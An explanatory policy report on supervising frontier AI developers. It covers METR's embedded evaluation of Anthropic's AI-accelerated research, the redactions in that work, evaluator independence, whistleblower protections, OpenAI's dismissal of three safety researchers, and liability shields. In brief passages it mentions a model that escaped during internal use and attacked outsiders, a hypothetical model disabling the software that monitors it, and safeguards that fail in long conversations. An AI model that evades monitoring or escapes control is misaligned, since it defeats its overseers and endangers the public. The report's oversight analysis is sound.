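METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed it internal forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models),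 which it used mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, probably came from AI, but it was very unsure about that share.

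The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

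Working inside Anthropic gave evaluators access to newer models that outsiders could not have tested, which modestly raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that anyone looking only at the company's public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The internal models made that explanation much less plausible.

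METR was also able to compare Anthropic's private August risk report with the public one, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic reported that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than 2x. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

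The public wording may have been literally true, and an auditor checking it for false statements might well have approved it. But readers would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than its own staff believed. METR could see this only because it had both versions.

In a separate METR *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current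 ones. METR's findings may have hastened this admission, though Anthropic could have been planning it anyway.

METR had been able to do much less with documents alone. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It judged the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had nothing else to go on. Outside evidence, including its own tests, led it to accept that the risk was very low. By November it could examine the data for which the survey had been a poor substitute.

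### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and to say that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

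Anthropic's reason is plausible. METR had been studying what makes AI research go faster, so its full report might have helped rivals speed up their own, which many people who worry about AI would not want either. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree. The published figures, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, are not enough to settle the matter.

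Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The essay argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly. If evaluators published only verdicts, a company could pick a lenient evaluator and nobody would know. The November assessment only partly met that standard.

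Bank supervision has a similar problem, but an examiner's superiors, inspectors general and sometimes Congress can read the secret material. Nobody has a comparable right to read METR's full findings. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less confrontational arrangement would give a second evaluator, or a government body such as CAISI, a routine right to read the unredacted report and say whether the public version was fair. This would cost little and not pass secrets to competitors.

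The right to redact any non-public information also looks broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October. The next reports by the six-person team will show whether the new terms let METR publish more of its evidence.

### Are the evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections to a client would probably have to withdraw.

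Another objection is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth a lot. Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

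Axios also found that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

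METR's refusal of cash addresses the crudest kind of dependence, the kind that led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. Tokens spent on analysing Anthropic's data are arguably more like the desk a bank provides for its examiners than a fee. But neither disclosure nor refusing cash reduces the risk of cultural capture. METR could reduce that risk by keeping anyone with a close relationship at a company off the team that assesses it.

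METR's published work is some evidence of its independence, since METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and its August wording too mild. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR and Anthropic both believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast, and a finding that Anthropic is moving even faster than it admitted fits that belief. Such a finding might even impress investors. A finding against Anthropic's commercial interests, such as a judgement that it should not release a model it wanted to sell, would be stronger evidence.

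Gyges's complaint about numbers is harder to answer. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR also works with OpenAI, and has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The two and a half people who studied Anthropic's research were about a sixth of the smallest bank-style team suggested earlier. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which will let it grow. At $1 million per person per year, that would pay for teams of 15 at five developers for just under a year.

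### The conditions evaluators want

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several people who work for evaluators also signed, among them Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. They set five minimum conditions:

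- Evaluators should be independent. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, who should be free to publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
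- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether by lawsuit or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR nearly meets the last condition, but its choice of Accenture fits poorly with the first. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. It could still usefully check, for example, whether a control operates as described, but Anthropic should not present it as an independent judge of risk. At OpenAI, Apollo's limited access and the rule about employees' statements both fail to meet the fifth condition. Staff may also be wary of speaking frankly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact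 with METR.

The letter would probably not have prevented the November redactions. Its signatories accept temporary redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic could say that its methods for speeding up research qualify. Someone other than the company would have to decide which interests are critical. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. METR did say whether redactions affected its conclusions, and that is the main reason outsiders know how much is missing.

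### What a bank examiner has that METR lacks

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the evaluators' position inside the company better than it fits their powers. A bank examiner's agency can legally require documents, while METR has to ask for them. When Anthropic refuses, METR can complain in its report, but it cannot turn to a regulator to compel an answer. Several politicians and researchers want to make embedded evaluation compulsory, which would change this, but no American law yet requires it.

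A bank also cannot remove its examiners for being difficult, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Gyges argues that METR's staff know the company can throw them out if they "don't play nice". Doing so would be embarrassing after such public promises, so the threat may be weak at the moment. It could become much stronger if public attention moved elsewhere, or if a company had something serious to hide and preferred the bad publicity to disclosure.

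The largest difference between these evaluators and bank examiners is in sanctions. An evaluator might learn on a Friday that an unreleased model has been disabling the software that monitors it, and that the company plans to let thousands of engineers use the model from Monday. The evaluator could warn a senior manager and perhaps the board, and could later publish a report after the company had checked it for secrets. If the managers disagreed, the model would still go into use on Monday. A bank examiner in a comparable position could alert superiors who have the power to order a halt.

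Embedded evaluators can publish their findings, an advantage over bank examiners, who must keep theirs secret. Within three months of the release of Anthropic's risk report, while the company was still deciding what to do about its research, METR told the public that the report had been too mild. Publicity is a real sanction for companies that compete for customers, staff and investors by claiming to be safe. It works poorly when a company makes no such claims or can redact the finding.

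A public authority could combine its legal powers with an outside evaluator's knowledge of the companies. METR already gives the EU's AI Office technical assistance, and if the office used its legal powers to send METR into a developer, the company could not simply end the visit. But the office would first have to consider METR's recent contracts with developers, and the access agreements that gave METR its knowledge of these companies might count against METR.

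## What do whistleblowers add that examiners cannot?

Examiners and embedded evaluators have to work out what to ask, while an employee who has watched a problem develop already knows about it and may also know what the company left out of its official account.

In August 2026 OpenAI replied to questions from Congressman Greg Casar about the Hugging Face break-in. Months before the attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives had answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply mentioned none of this, according to a 29 October letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats, which relied on The New York Times for its account of the warnings (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Nobody could have spotted the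 omission by reading the reply, and an examiner would have had to guess that such a warning existed before asking for it.

But insiders can report only what someone has noticed. Anthropic's staff overlooked the January break-in for about seven months, so none of them could have reported it during that time. Employees also see only part of a company and can be sincerely wrong about the rest.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

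In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the press exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Money seemed to be a strong incentive for employees to expose fraud. American law lets an insider sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of whatever the government recovers. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, against 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee was fired, quit under pressure, or had their job changed significantly after speaking up.

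These shares cover only detected frauds. The same three economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so employees miss or tolerate a lot. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a safety problem. A bookkeeper who invents a customer knows it is wrong, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a monitoring system is good enough.

### Do rewards attract bad tips?

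Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. To test whether these rewards deterred accounting fraud, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to them with companies whose staff could already earn similar rewards under state law. Fraud became 12–22% less likely at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

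Larger rewards do not seem to attract mainly false claims, which is another worry about paying whistleblowers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied whistleblowers' lawsuits over fraud against the government, using differences in the size of the rewards. Larger rewards brought more lawsuits, but the government also investigated the cases for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted false claims, those shares should have fallen.

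Sorting the tips is still a burden. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. It can bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, but the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays" in the programme.

A supervisor of five to ten developers would have an easier job, because relatively few people work on frontier models. It could ask each whistleblower for a model version, a date and the name of a log, then send an examiner to check. Offering a worthwhile reward would be harder. A reward of 30 per cent of California's maximum penalty for a single violation would be $300,000, and a researcher at a leading developer may have several times that in shares.

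### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI badly

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a promise never to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

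Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Suppose an engineer finds that nobody reads the alarms from a system that monitors AI agents. If no law requires the company to read them, the engineer may break a confidentiality agreement by reporting the problem and have no whistleblower protection. American law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

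Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained about these terms in an open letter in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. The criticism was fair, since a regulator can do little with a general warning. But confidentiality terms probably explain some of the vagueness, because they cover the details a regulator would find useful.

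Retaliation is also difficult to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

Banking is a better starting point because a federal statute protects bank employees who tell a banking regulator about gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as well as illegal conduct. Even that statute has limits, as Carmen Segarra found when a judge dismissed her lawsuit against the New York Fed.

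### The protections for AI workers

California and the EU now have rules that cover some AI workers. Congress has a broader bill but has not passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
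| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could allow theft, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in some cases | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their managers |
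| Remedy | A lawsuit for a court order against retaliation, plus legal fees | Compensation and interim relief; the employer must justify any penalty | A Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Because the law requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, an employee can now report a violation of that framework as a breach of the law.

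Few people qualify for whistleblower protection under California's SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law does not cover contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who trains models and sees colleagues skip a safety test, because assessing risk is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct.

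The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, and officials can send them follow-up questions, which helps because a first tip is rarely complete. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. It also covers people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who do so because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

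But most frontier developers' researchers work in the United States, and a European court could do little for someone dismissed in San Francisco. The directive also protects only reports of breaches, so the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models in testing affects whistleblowers too. An employee who reported a dangerous experiment would be protected only if a court found that the Act applied or that the employee had reasonable grounds for thinking it did.

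The federal bill would fix most of these problems. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but supporters were still campaigning for it in October 2026. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them. A narrower bill, introduced on 9 October by two Democrats and a Republican, would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

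### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get rival companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable by humans. Jasmine Wang had co-led work on safety cases.

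Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

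OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak followed policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. They say Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three also deny giving The Information its September story about OpenAI's Astra model, saying that the story damaged their own efforts.

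The next day, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

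Later reports gave some of OpenAI's reasons for firing the researchers. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. It suspected them of leaking model designs. It had reason to be nervous, since police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

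The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published any of the messages or named the policy each person broke. The researchers have given more detail, but only their own account, and evidence that would have helped one side may have been lost because messages were set to disappear. Many people use that setting out of habit, but it was a poor choice for discussing a sensitive investigation. Wang's case had little to do with outside evaluators, which supports OpenAI's claim that the reasons went beyond METR. That claim also suggests that contact with METR was one of the reasons.

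OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent it (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*).

### Who decides what staff may tell an evaluator?

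The three say they were doing their jobs, and none claims to have exposed hidden wrongdoing to METR, so "apparent whistleblowers", as twenty House Democrats called them, doesn't quite fit. SB 53 would probably not have helped them, because its list of people to whom staff may report a danger doesn't include outside evaluators.

OpenAI invited METR in, wrote the rules on what staff could tell it, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the punishment. No outsider with access to the evidence has checked whether it acted fairly. Staff who don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired will probably say less to the next evaluator. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but some staff have very likely become more careful.

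They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has not done so, and signed a new agreement with METR in November. But the terms it gave Apollo Research restrict publishing what employees say, which gives OpenAI a good deal of control over these conversations.

A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, but it could publish a rule listing what staff may share with each evaluator. A law could also require a developer to send the supervisor its evidence whenever it dismisses somebody who has dealt with an evaluator in the past year. The supervisor could review the evidence in confidence and say whether it supported the stated reason. Some employees who expected to lose their jobs for poor work might then contact an evaluator just to trigger this review. Examiners would spend time on these personnel disputes, though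 there should not be many cases with so few developers.

### When the supervisor ignores the tip

Whistleblowers offer little protection against capture if they can report only to the captured agency. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008 and never uncovered the fraud. Pav Gill's documents about Wirecard had an effect because they went to the Financial Times while BaFin was protecting the company.

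An inspector general can read an agency's confidential files and find out what happened to a tip, so it is the best route for a complaint about the supervisor itself. But inspectors general usually report after the harm has occurred, and they cannot order a company to do anything. They are also not fully independent, as President Trump showed when he dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An industry-run body modelled on FINRA might have no inspector general at all unless Congress created one.

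Legislators can hold hearings and embarrass both the company and its supervisor. The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking it to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place. OpenAI could ignore the letter because the Democrats were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena by themselves. They will be able to from January, when they take control of both chambers.

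**The press** works quickly and is hard for an agency to ignore. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, posted a resignation letter warning that AI could escape human control. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify before the New York City Council the following month. But public attention fades, and the legislation soon stalled again. Journalists also cannot inspect a model to check whether a claim is true. SB 53 does not protect people who go to them, and some details, such as how to get past a safeguard against biological weapons, should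 never appear in a newspaper.

These routes would work better if they did not depend on a frightened employee choosing the right one. The supervisor's reporting channel could automatically send a copy of every tip about a serious risk to an inspector general, who would ask after 60 days what the examiners had done. A captured supervisor could still do nothing, but it would have to explain why to someone outside the agency's chain of command. The copies would give thieves another place to look for developers' secrets, so the inspector general would need the same security as the examiners.

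## Does being supervised shield a developer from blame?

The SEC never uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud, but its examinations helped him attract money. Kotz (2009), then the agency's inspector general, reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that when potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them the SEC had already examined his business. Supervision could help an AI developer attract money in the same way. It could also protect the developer in court, if the law lets a company use official approval as a defence.

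### When official attention looks like approval

The SEC's examinations never tested whether Madoff's trades were real. In 2004 and 2005, two teams from different offices examined him at the same time, and one learned of the other only from Madoff. Both looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). One team drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because reading the reply would take too long. Investors who heard that the SEC had examined Madoff probably assumed it had checked that his trades were real.

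Several private firms looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and, without any power to demand documents, concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise. They did better than the people who relied on the SEC. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found no evidence that personal or financial ties had influenced the examiners, so even a supervisor that hasn't been captured can give a company false credibility.

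Investors seem to value supervision, since the shares of small bank holding companies fell when the Fed reduced their reporting requirements. In May 2009 the Fed published how much extra capital each of the largest American banks would need to survive a deeper recession. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short, but that share prices fell further where the shortfall was larger than expected. Those results gave investors useful figures. A bare statement that officials have examined a company tells investors almost nothing, but it can still reassure them.

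Frontier developers already mention official testing in public. Anthropic, on a web page about its voluntary commitments, names Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models, in a sentence that does not give their results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, which a customer who sees only the testers' names would not know.

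Share buyers may be harder to impress. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes failures by AI agents as an operational risk that could cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation or lost trust among business customers. It advises them to study what Anthropic's filing discloses about incidents, governance and testing. A misleading boast is also riskier in a filing than on a web page, because American investors can sue a company over a materially misleading registration statement without proving intent to deceive.

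Official testing would help a developer most in a lawsuit if the tests covered the kind of harm at issue. Government testers have concentrated on dangers such as hacking and weapons, so their results would be of little use to OpenAI in lawsuits over users' suicides. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to one such suit, brought by the parents of a 16-year-old, partly by arguing that he had misused ChatGPT. Government testing would matter much more if criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computers after CAISI had tested the model's hacking skills.

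### What courts make of official approval

Many American lawsuits over accidental harm allege negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. A company can defend itself by showing that it followed every regulation, and the jury may treat this as evidence of care. In most states this does not settle the case, because a reasonable company might have done more than the regulations required. A supervisor's review of an AI developer would probably carry similar weight today.

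Federal pre-emption gives companies much stronger protection. When federal law overrides a state-law claim, victims cannot bring it, however careless the company was. Two Supreme Court cases about FDA-approved products show how much depends on the statute's wording.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. The Court ruled that Riegel's claims about the catheter's design and warnings could not proceed because the medical device statute bars states from adding to the FDA's requirements, and the Court treated the duties that juries enforce as state requirements. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, who lost a hand and forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The Court let her keep damages of about $6.7 million because the prescription drug statute has no such bar and the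 company could have strengthened its warning label without waiting for the FDA.

The majorities also viewed lawsuits differently. In *Riegel*, the majority reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. In *Wyeth*, the majority noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits uncover hazards and encourage companies to disclose them. An AI supervisor with 15 people per developer would also have limited resources. As with Levine's drug, a model's developer can usually tighten the safeguards without asking anyone. But Congress could override the lawsuits with a single clause, as it did for medical devices.

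A safe harbour protects only companies that meet a stated standard, and it usually has exceptions. Michigan adopted one for medicines in the 1990s and repealed it in 2023. Under it, patients could not sue a drug company over an FDA-approved medicine unless, for instance, the company had deceived the FDA to get it approved. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found the deception. Such an exception does little for victims if the agency is too embarrassed, or too close to the company, to admit that the company deceived it.

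Secrecy makes it even harder for victims to prove their case. Bank supervisors can often keep their opinions and recommendations out of lawsuits, although a judge can order disclosure for good reason and facts are not protected. If AI supervision followed the same rules, a jury might hear that a model had passed its review but not that an examiner had called its filters weak.

### Trading certification for protection

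Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, has suggested protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary, and nobody could sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, for harm that others caused by misusing its model.

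A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private regulator withdrew the certificate. The commission could also revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would expose every developer it had certified. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. But with only five to ten developers, revoking one licence might expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once. The commission might hesitate to do that, much as the Comptroller once hesitated to close banks.

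Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic service like electricity or the telephone, and that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits would also let judges and juries without expertise write the first safety standards case by case, and lawyers would tend to pursue the richest company, which may not be the most blameworthy. Only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. These are real weaknesses of lawsuits, but the comparison with telephones is less convincing. A phone company supplies a line, while a model might supply working attack code, and its developer can train it to refuse.

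The protection would not cover a model that escaped during internal use and attacked outsiders, so it would have given OpenAI no defence over the Hugging Face break-in.

California lawmakers considered a similar trade. The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered civil immunity for harm from AI that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defence, which a company has to raise and prove. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers to be cautious about who certifies that a company is making a good-faith effort.

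By 1 May the protection had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This may protect developers less than it appears to, because anyone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. How much it helped a company would depend on how much evidence a victim needed to overcome it.

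Later versions of SB 813 set up a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations" (California Legislature, *SB 813* analysis). The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 on 30 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), and it became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

### Pre-emption in the plans of 2026

OpenAI's June blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" but would override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". Khan calls the opposition to safe harbors a stance rather than a standard, because the blueprint does not settle whether complying with the federal rules would be a full defence or only evidence of care. Khan also expects years of litigation over which risks count as the same unless Congress defines the phrase.

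Anthropic (2026) was much clearer in its June framework. It said that federal law should leave people's state-law claims intact, and that compliance alone should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability".

The bill the company was circulating by October would have left the states less power. It would have overridden some of their laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while sparing those on child safety and civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would also have barred state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Victims might still have won damages. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state law was "not precise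 enough" and that the company would revise it.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A developer could cite *Riegel* and argue that a jury's verdict imposes such an obligation. The Senate Commerce Committee published a similar warning about a proposed bar on state AI regulation. It argued that the Supreme Court counts injury lawsuits as "regulating" and that the bar would block wrongful-death cases.

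One sentence in the law stating that people can still sue for damages would remove most of the doubt. In a later draft statute, Ball endorses keeping states' general laws, including the common law of negligence. A Senate bill published by the Office of Sen. Blackburn combines a federal evaluation programme with sections on developers' liability, so Congress could enact both.

### A model that passes review and then does harm

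Suppose a supervisor reviews a new model's safeguards against hacking and lets the developer release it. Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down hospital computers in several states. Patients die, and the damage reaches $2 billion. The criminals had discovered that the model's filters fail in very long conversations. Whether the victims could recover any money would depend on who knew about this flaw.

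| Before the release | Ordinary negligence law | Ball's safe harbour | Full pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew about the flaw | Victims can win if reasonable testing would have found it | Victims lose | Victims lose |
| The developer knew and hid it from the supervisor | Victims have a strong case if they can find the evidence | Victims can win if they prove deceit | Victims lose unless the law makes an exception |
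| The developer told the supervisor, who cleared the model anyway | Victims can use the developer's own warning against it | Victims lose unless the release was reckless or grossly negligent | Victims lose |

The best argument for a shield comes from the third case. Under ordinary law, the developer's warning to the supervisor becomes some of the best evidence against the developer. Its lawyers would have reason to advise engineers to write less down and answer only what examiners ask. With a shield, its lawyers would want the supervisor to know everything. A supervisor depends heavily on what companies tell it, so a shield could improve safety at every developer, including those that never face a lawsuit.

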